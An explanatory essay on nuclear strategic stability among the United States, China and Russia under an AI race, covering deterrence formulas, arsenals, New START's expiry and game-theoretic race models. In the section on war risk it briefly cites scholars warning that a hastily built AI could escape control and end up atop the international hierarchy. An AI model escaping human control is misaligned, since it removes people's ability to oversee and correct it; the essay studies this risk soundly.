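# Strategic stability between major powers under competing state and private development of AI

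## What strategic stability means, and where the major powers stand

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals deter each other and neither has reason to start or escalate a war out of fear or haste. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and governments still invoke it. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States committed to maintaining strategic stability in a short joint declaration when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not define the term.

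Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect strategic stability in at least two ways. It may help one side find the missiles and submarines that the other relies on for retaliation, and the prospect that it will give the leading country a large advantage in power may make rivals afraid to wait and see. Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build much of the world's AI, under rules that differ considerably between the United States, China, Russia and Europe.

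### Deterrence and retaliation

A state deters an opponent by persuading it that an attack would bring it more harm than gain. Between nuclear powers, that harm would come from retaliation, so deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This requires weapons that survive the attack, which a large arsenal does not guarantee. A thousand bombs at three known airfields might all be destroyed in the first half-hour, while a few dozen on a submarine that nobody can find would remain. The Cold War powers therefore spent heavily on submarines, mobile launchers and hardened silos. Because a surviving missile is useless if no order can reach it, they also spent on nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces.

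If both sides have a secure second strike, neither can win by going first. Oddly, this means each should want the other's retaliatory force to be safe. By this reasoning, building forces for counterforce, which means attacking the opponent's weapons and command systems, is more dangerous than building them to attack cities, even though it sounds more humane.

Governments never fully acted on that conclusion, so strategic stability was always partly an aspiration. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* summarises the historian Francis Gavin's argument that the United States never truly accepted that an adversary's nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its Cold War planners hoped to make a nuclear war winnable.

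Strategic stability is also narrower than peace. Russia's war in Ukraine has brought heavy losses to both Russia and Western-backed Ukraine without the use of nuclear weapons. On one reading in the same essay, fear of nuclear escalation has itself left room for fighting below the nuclear level, a pattern scholars call the stability-instability paradox.

Strategists divide strategic stability into two parts, which operate on different timescales. One is crisis stability, which exists when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Thomas Schelling, perhaps the best-known American strategic theorist of the period, worried most about how states behave when deciding whether to strike first. A government that does not want war may still consider striking because it expects an attack, and its rival, guessing this, then has more reason to strike too. Vulnerable weapons drive this cycle. A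 leader whose forces can survive an attack can wait for proof that one is coming, but a leader with vulnerable forces may adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors report incoming missiles) or authorize commanders in advance to fire without further orders. Both measures make retaliation more certain but also make it easier to start a war by mistake.

Arms-race stability exists when, over a period of years, neither side feels driven to build new weapons to avoid falling dangerously behind. In Cold War thinking, a secure second strike also supports this stability, because extra warheads add little once retaliation is certain. Stability weakens when a development casts doubt on retaliation, or when planners do not know what the other side is building and so tend to assume the worst. Treaties with fixed ceilings and inspections were meant to reduce that uncertainty.

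The two kinds of stability can conflict. A country that moves its missiles onto submarines improves crisis stability because it becomes harder to disarm, but its rival may see only a growing force and build more weapons in response.

### When striking first pays

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a short formula that shows what crisis stability depends on. The paper is about races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people). It uses the nuclear standoff as a contrasting case, drawing on Robert Powell's game theory of brinkmanship.

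Let V be the prize a state would win by disarming its opponent, π the chance that a first strike succeeds in disarming it, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting the attack. The attacker gains V with probability π, suffers D with probability 1 − π, and pays I either way. The expected payoff of striking is therefore πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero. Striking beats waiting only if the prize exceeds the value at which the two are equal:

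V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The numbers below are only illustrative, because nobody can measure these quantities, and the units are arbitrary. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, V* is about 122 if the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disarming its opponent, 1,020 if the chance is 50 per cent, and 9,100 if it is 10 per cent. Making the victim's forces hard enough to destroy that the chance falls from 90 to 10 per cent therefore raises the threshold for attack about seventy-five times. Doubling the damage from retaliation, D, to 2,000 while π stays at 0.9 raises it only from 122 to 233, so enlarging an arsenal that an enemy can find and hit does much less to deter an attack than making it survivable.

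The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that waiting is safe, which leaders doubt in a crisis. If a leader believes that waiting carries a one-in-ten chance of an attack that would inflict a loss of 1,000, waiting has an expected loss of 100, which is subtracted from the numerator. With π at 0.9, the threshold falls from 122 to about 11. With π at 0.1, it falls only from 9,100 to 8,100. If the suspicion rises to 12 per cent in the vulnerable case, where π is 0.9, the threshold drops below zero, and striking is the better choice even for a leader who wants nothing from the war. This is Schelling's loop, in which fear of being attacked becomes a reason to attack. Survivable forces break it by keeping the threshold high even when leaders doubt that waiting is safe.

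One limit of the formula is that leaders act on what they believe π to be, and a new technology can inflate that belief well before it changes the actual value. Another is that frightened people under time pressure don't compute expected values, which is why *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats the presumption of rationality as untenable. The formula is still useful for identifying how AI could affect stability. If AI-assisted surveillance, drone swarms and fast, precise missiles together made mobile launchers and submarines easier to find, they would change π, the term that matters most.

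### The arsenals in late 2026

The best public estimates come from a small group of researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation. The table's warhead figures are for the start of 2026 and come from the group's regularly updated page, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The launcher figures come from *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026), and those for the United States and Russia date from September 2022, when the two countries last exchanged them.

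| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed with forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 |
| All warheads, including retired ones | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 659 | 540 | about 492 |

These numbers are uncertain. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) think 4,400 is more likely.

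China's warhead total is the smallest of the three and the only one changing much. It has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a companion survey by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), calls that growth feasible but dependent on several unknowns, such as how many of its new silos China will fill. The survey can match the Pentagon's present count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to those silos. American forecasts have also been too high before. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 460 Chinese warheads by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. Still, the silos exist, and Beijing has barely acknowledged them.

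The purpose of China's nuclear buildup is disputed. Many in Washington see it as a rapid push for parity. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, based on Chinese sources, that since the 1960s the size of the force has followed leaders' judgments about who the main adversary is, and that the adversary has changed. If Zhang is right, the growth has an endpoint, but that endpoint depends on what the United States builds, including missile defence.

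China still stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their missiles. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the few it may now deploy would strengthen its second-strike capability once paired with an early-warning system still in development. Under the formula, a stronger second-strike capability makes a first strike against China less tempting. It also alarms the two larger powers, so the same programme can improve crisis stability while weakening arms-race stability.

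Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each. The treaty, which the two countries signed in 2010, also required inspections and regular notifications. (The higher deployed figures in the table include weapons stored at bomber bases, so they do not mean that either side cheated.) Russia suspended inspections and stopped its notifications during the war in Ukraine, but the State Department estimated that it did not significantly exceed the caps, according to CBS News' *Arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons to expire*.

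In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Donald Trump called that day for a new and better treaty. On 11 February, Russian officials said they would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. Some restraint therefore remains, but it rests on Russia's word and no one is verifying it.

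It is debatable how much the treaty's expiry in February 2026 weakened strategic stability. Thomas Wright, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told RFE/RL that the treaty had been a "zombie extension" since 2023, a shell without verification. That is fair with regard to inspections, but the legal ceiling had remained, and it spared planners from preparing for the worst case. The expiry therefore mainly harms arms-race stability, since it did not make submarines any easier to find.

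Nothing has replaced the treaty. The Shenzhen declaration repeated the old statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the leaders gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, although Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that AI guardrails were good. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), pointed out that the five oldest nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

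### Why three is harder than two

The United States now wants any new agreement to include China. China refuses, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Even if the three governments trusted one another more, another difficulty would remain.

Two rivals can settle on equal arsenals, but three cannot if each wants to match the other two combined. If the United States insists on at least as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia insists on at least as many as the United States and China together, adding the two conditions cancels the American and Russian totals, so both can hold only if China has no warheads. The United States actually has 3,700 warheads, against a combined 5,020 for Russia and China. If China reached 1,000, the combined figure would be 5,400, and if the United States built up to match it, Russia would face 6,400 American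 and Chinese warheads.

If deterrence requires only a secure second strike, a state doesn't have to match its rivals. It needs enough surviving warheads to make an attack ruinous, and three states can all have that at once, so their arsenals might coexist indefinitely. This holds less well the more governments plan for counterforce. A state that means to destroy its opponents' missiles needs more warheads whenever either opponent adds launchers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. A war between two of the three would also leave each of them facing the third with whatever warheads remained, so each state has reason to hold a reserve, which looks like a surplus to the others.

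Lewis expects China's build-up to push the United States to load more warheads onto existing missiles and later to add launchers, and Russia to respond in turn. Lewis also considers such increases hard to stop once they are in the budget. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), American advocates of larger deployments already cite China as the reason. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists American worry about China's growth, along with the war in Ukraine, among the key obstacles to extending New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that did not include China.

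Perry World House also doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear "peers". China is not yet a peer in warheads, since even 1,000 would be about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. It is closer to being one in launchers. All three countries are below the old limit of 700, and Lewis proposes that each simply pledge to stay there, which satellites could check without inspectors. The pledge would not stop China from adding warheads, as he concedes, but it might buy time.

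### Who builds AI, and five views of the danger

The nuclear rivals also compete in AI, where companies do much of the development. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes companies and governments competing to develop the most advanced systems while the American, Chinese and Russian militaries race to adopt AI tools. In the United States, the leading developers, or frontier labs, are private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which work under few binding rules. China's best-known developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also companies, but the government sets goals, licenses products and can command firms. Russia relies on large domestic companies close to the state, notably the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Europe has a smaller group of private developers, such as France's Mistral, under more binding law. The American system tends toward light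 regulation and the Chinese one toward state direction, but Washington also buys from its AI companies and restricts what they may export, and Chinese firms compete hard with one another for customers.

Analysts disagree about how the AI rivalry affects the nuclear one, and most of the debate is among five views. One is that an AI race raises the risk of war, because a state that fears falling permanently behind may prefer to fight while it still can. A nearly opposite view is that one side's clear lead keeps the peace, because a rival with no prospect of catching up has little to gain from a challenge. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, think rivals can deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Others expect ordinary nuclear deterrence to hold because AI will not make a disarming first strike reliable enough for any rational leader to try. And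 some believe rivals can agree to limit the most dangerous uses of AI, or its development, without first trusting each other.

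## The view that an AI race raises the risk of war

On this view, an AI race can raise the risk of war even if no government wants one, as long as the country pulling ahead has no convincing way to reassure the one falling behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war. A war that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is called a preventive war, whereas a pre-emptive strike answers an attack that seems imminent.

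### The commitment problem

War is costly, so two governments that know each other's strength should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell developed the point in 2006, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his paper as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything.

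In a made-up example, countries A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for the next ten years. Their forces are equal, so each has an even chance of winning a war and keeping the whole territory, and a war would cost each side 150. Fighting is worth 350 to each side (half of 1,000, minus 150) and an even split is worth 500, so both are better off splitting the territory.

Now suppose that B will be so strong after one year that A's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent. A can then no longer credibly threaten to fight, because a war over the remaining 900 would bring it only 90 on average and cost it 150, so B can take everything. Before then, the most B can give A is the first year's entire income of 100, which is less than the 350 A can expect from fighting at once. B would promise to go on splitting evenly, since 500 is better than the 350 it expects from a war. But A knows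 that B will have no reason to keep the promise in year two, so A attacks, and both do worse than they would have under the split.

A slow shift in power leaves room for a bargain that a sudden one rules out. If A's chance of winning falls only from 50 to 45 per cent over the year, A could still fight in year two and expect 255, so B has to leave it at least that much. By also handing over nearly all of the first year's income, B can bring A's total above 350.

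### What AI would add

AI could cause a sudden shift in power. The fear is that one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest describe the worst thing a government might do with such a lead as "trampling", which means threatening another country's survival. They ask how the United States could convince China or Russia that it would not do this.

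They find two difficulties. The first is that American restraint today is weak evidence of how the United States would act with far more power and far fewer constraints. Governments often make a promise credible by putting something at stake, such as their reputation. But an aggressive government could accept that stake, behave well until it had a decisive lead, and then break its word, because the gain would far exceed the penalty. The second is that intentions change. Even if Beijing trusted the current American president, it would have to trust later ones too, and it might expect anyone's intentions to become more aggressive once domination was possible.

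Private ownership of AI does little to reassure rival states. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

Rendall and colleagues see war as one of three dangers in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. The other two are losing control of the AI and being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it may not be the one that started the race. Besides the commitment problem, they argue that AI capability can't be counted the way missiles can, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger, and each may enter a confrontation expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks could make these misjudgments worse, because a country might not know that an opponent had compromised its systems. A confrontation could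 arise over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute.

The third danger, loss of control, makes the race worse for the winner as well. A government in a hurry has less time to research how to keep AI under control, is less willing to share that research with its rival, and has more reason for secrecy. Rendall and colleagues write that if the system then escaped control, it could end up at the top of the international hierarchy instead of the country that built it.

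Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, makes a related case, with an emphasis on pace, in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and Perry World House volume (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The Cold War powers took many years to develop deterrence theory, hotlines and regular military dialogue, whereas one AI release can change companies' competitive positions within weeks. A government that believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike on incomplete information. (Brundage calls this preemptive war, but he is describing preventive war.) He also thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did, and outside testers who once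 had months with a new model often had days or weeks.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for the United States to race is also a reason to expect the race to be dangerous. Advocates of racing say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, China can see this too, and concern for its own survival would give it strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds.

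### What the game models show

Tan's paper, the source of the first-strike formula, is mainly a model of this race. Two countries are developing AGI and each decides when to deploy it. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI, I is the leader's cost of deploying it, and q is the chance that it turns out to be safe. (Tan writes q as π, but in the first-strike formula that letter stood for the chance of disarming an enemy.) If the AGI is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

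Leader: L = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: F = SqV − (1 − q)D

Each country wants to be the leader whenever L is greater than F. The catastrophe term, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines and cancels out, so leading is better once V exceeds

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)q)

D does not appear in this threshold, which means that a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only above a second threshold, which does contain D:

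V_S = (I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q)

When the value of AGI is between V_P and V_S, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", each country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If I = 10, D = 1,000, the chance of safety is 50%, and the follower gets none of AGI's value, then V_P is 20 and V_S is 1,020. If AGI is worth 500, the leader's expected payoff is −260 and the follower's is −500, so both countries want to lead. Doubling D does not change V_P.

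When the follower gets nothing, the threshold V_S has the same form as the first-strike formula, with the chance of safe AGI in place of the chance of disarming the enemy. Yet the threshold restrains a nuclear attacker but not a country in the AI race. A government avoids retaliation by holding back from a first strike, but if it holds back from deploying AGI, its rival's AGI may still cause the catastrophe it was trying to avoid. The follower cannot threaten retaliation either, since Tan assumes that a leader with safe AGI would dominate it in every field.

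A country has more reason to rush if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. With D at 1,000, Tan's threshold falls to −150, so the country would rush to deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, to keep the rival from deploying first.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the follower cannot retaliate. Tan assumes this rather than deriving it, but a follower with nuclear missiles on submarines could still retaliate if the leader tried to trample it, unless the leader's AI had first found a way to disable the missiles. The second is that if one country waits, its rival will deploy. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way. But if neither country deploys, both get zero, which is better than −260. So anywhere in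 the suicide region, each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and would otherwise race.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. This offers more hope of restraint than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon start from a prisoner's dilemma in a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

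Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds of play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating in the next round. That may not work when a breakthrough might end the game. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

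The risk of a shared catastrophe can restrain the players in Root's model but not in Tan's, probably because Root's players can cooperate, while Tan's countries can only lead or follow. If that is right, fear of AI itself could slow the race, but only when each government believes that the other will slow down too. None of these models gives a probability of war, because their payoffs are assumptions. Tan's model also gives countries no option to attack, so it can explain why neither might stop racing, but the commitment problem is needed to explain why the one falling behind might attack.

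### Would leaders act on it?

A government will not go to war to prevent superintelligence if it does not believe superintelligence is coming. Rendall and colleagues concede that officials may dismiss it as science fiction, and they doubt that China is racing toward it, at least in public. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, even while Donald Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that thought it was in a struggle for survival would be unlikely to sell its rival advanced chips. But these beliefs can change. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives about 70 per cent odds that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone obtains superintelligence. That estimate is one author's judgment, and it rests on an expectation that Chinese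 awareness will grow as AI improves.

In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes a trap for people who advise governments, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant has obvious dangers too. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his company faces this problem.

Patell and Guest point out that leaders would also have to believe that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use that advantage to trample others. If a Chinese leader gave each of these an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. That is still alarming when the state's survival is at stake. But war against a nuclear power also puts the state's survival at risk, and immediately, so Patell and Guest argue that even partial reassurance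 might keep a rival from attacking.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. This makes a deliberate preventive war less likely, but it doesn't reduce the risk of war by mistake. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that faster, more open development might be safer, whereas Brundage thinks speed is the problem. Openness seems to matter more than speed, because a fast race in secret would leave governments worried about both uncertainty and speed.

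An attack might also fail. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a national AI programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over work that looks harmless. But governments sometimes run enormous risks to stop an unfavourable shift in power. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. However, those missiles were weapons that American aircraft had photographed, and Kennedy had the option of a blockade.

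### The case of China's bomb, 1963–64

Soon afterwards, the United States had to decide whether to launch a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme. China was building its first nuclear weapon and could not yet retaliate with one, while the American arsenal was enormous. Washington seriously considered crippling the programme (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson later reconstructed the debate from declassified records. Military planners studied options that included bombing. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

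Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to have very little effect on the balance of power and thought China would be cautious with it. Bombing might miss important facilities, and at best it would delay the programme. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather allow a Chinese test than launch an unprovoked attack, and the president accepted their advice. China tested its bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so they had misread part of the programme that some officials wanted to destroy.

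This restraint is evidence against the view, because the attacker would have run much less risk than China or the United States would run today. The United States also did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. But Robert Johnson argued against a strike partly because he judged that a Chinese bomb would not shift the balance much, and the theory of the commitment problem predicts peace when the expected shift is small. The 1964 case therefore doesn't show what leaders would do about a shift they considered decisive. The problems of poor intelligence and incomplete strikes apply more directly to AI.

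In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and similarly conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The later version of their RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion. As quoted in Import AI, the study considers the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, its costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

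Their less expected finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The territorial example shows how that could happen. Suppose B's superiority begins in year two but lasts only two years, after which the forces are equal again and the even split returns. If B waits, it gets 550 over the remaining nine years. If it attacks at the start of year two, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 660. In this case B has a reason to fight because A cannot promise to stay weak.

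### A sudden and lasting lead

This view depends most on the assumption that AI could give one country a sudden and lasting lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the best-known statement of this assumption, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If the lead grows gradually, the weaker side has time to bargain or catch up. If it is sudden but brief, the weaker side has less to fear from waiting, although the leader may be tempted to use its advantage while it lasts.

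Some who warn of war also give reasons to doubt that a lead would last. Brundage says the leading companies are far from being able to stop skilled state spies from stealing their models, so other countries would not be far behind even if the United States stayed in front. But stealing a model would not supply the computing power needed to run it at scale, and a government might not know how much its spies had missed.

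The strongest evidence against the view would be that followers stay within a few months of the leader even as AI takes over more of the research, and that a gap of that size does not let the leader disarm anyone. The balance of power would then never shift as sharply as the commitment problem requires. If the gap widened as AI did more of the research, the case for expecting preventive war would be much stronger than it was when China was developing its bomb.

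## The view that one side's clear lead keeps the peace

In the made-up dispute between A and B, A attacked because B was about to become much stronger. If B had been that strong from the start, A would have expected to lose by fighting and accepted almost any terms B set. Advocates of primacy, meaning a lead too large for any rival to challenge, expect a lead gained through AI to keep the peace in roughly this way.

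The American government aims for such a lead. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Donald Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's stated reason, as Asia Times quoted it, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", and that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep it that way (Innocent, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

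People at the AI companies had made the case earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the source of the "mere months" remark, that democracies needed a healthy lead over authoritarian rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should get ahead, use AI to secure military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar appeal for a democratic lead that year. But *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from OpenAI, treats the possibility of a decisive advantage as an open question. None of the senior national security figures interviewed for it was confident of predicting how AI would change relations between states.

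### What a lead is supposed to do

The claim most relevant to strategic stability is that a lead deters attack, because a rival that expects to lose will not start a war. Bessent also thinks a lead makes rivals more willing to negotiate. He told CNBC in May 2026 that Beijing was interested in discussing AI guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He may be right, but a government that feared accidents or terrorists would want the same talks whoever was ahead.

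The early Cold War gives this claim partial support. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and had a much larger arsenal than the Soviet Union for many years after that. The two never fought each other directly, and the American lead may have deterred a major war. But it did not deter dangerous challenges such as the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, during the American monopoly, or the placement of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

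It is also unclear how much of a military advantage a lead in AI models gives. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, writes that approving a model for classified American military use can take over a year. His *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites reports that the United States planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. If rivals catch up before the armed forces have absorbed a new model, the lead in developing it may not deter them.

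Another argument is that a lead gives a country time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to make its AI safe. A country two years ahead could slow down for a year and still be first, whereas one two months ahead could not. This only helps if the leading country is willing to slow down, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of that. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A single company can't use the national lead this way either, because if it pauses, its American competitors will overtake it before any Chinese one does. That may be why the American industry leaders who called for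 a slowdown in 2026 wanted a coordinated one.

Advocates of primacy also argue that an authoritarian lead would be worse. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, according to Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Pruet and colleagues' interviewees worried more specifically that authoritarian governments would use AI to conduct pervasive surveillance, suppress dissent, or manipulate a population into supporting a war.

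Those dangers are serious, but this argument is about who should win, and a person could accept it and still think the race makes war more likely. Believing it may even raise that risk, since a government that equates second place with tyranny will accept more danger to avoid coming second. Graylin objects that the loudest advocates of primacy are AI companies and investors with a commercial interest in light regulation. He also rejects their claim that China would not slow down if America did, because China already regulates its AI industry more heavily than most countries.

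### Kreps's case for a shorter race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also favours moving quickly, but for a different reason. Her "Racing Toward Clarity" starts from the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. When a state arms to protect itself, its rivals cannot tell whether the weapons are defensive, so they assume the worst and arm too. AI makes this harder to escape because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, and because companies set timetables that their governments may not share. Kreps therefore thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states know that something powerful is coming but not how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

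She expects AGI itself to make crises easier to manage. It could estimate the economic damage from sanctions, for example, or the chance that a blockade would lead to war. Governments and companies would keep their own systems but agree on how to test them and present the results. If rivals' systems then gave similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

For a clear lead to keep the peace, each side must be able to follow the other's progress, at least through test results and how much computing power it uses. Kreps concedes that a state might lose by being open while its rival hid its work, that China might prefer secrecy, and that leaders could trust a wrong forecast.

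Whether a shorter race is safer depends on how much haste raises the annual risk of war. If, for illustration, that risk were 2 per cent a year, it would add up to about 33 per cent over 20 years but only about 10 per cent over five. If haste raised it to 8 per cent a year, the five-year risk would be about 34 per cent, and the shorter race would be no safer. A race a quarter as long is therefore safer only if its annual risk is less than about four times as high. Miles Brundage, who sees speed as the problem, would presumably doubt that the increase would be that small. He also expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage's date is closer to the truth, the race can't be shortened by much.

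Clarity could also make matters worse. Patell and Guest think a rival is easier to reassure when there are doubts about a decisive American advantage, and clarity could remove those doubts. Kreps's argument therefore works best if several countries advance together in the open. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first, so she disagrees with the advocates of primacy.

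### The rival that will not wait

The main objection to primacy is the commitment problem, in which a rival that expects to be subordinated may act before the lead is complete. Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, and a Chinese official could plausibly conclude the same about an American lead.

Pruet and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what such an official might fear. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the next decade would bring a century's worth of progress. A government that relied on hidden submarines for retaliation might feel unable to wait to find out whether they could stay hidden.

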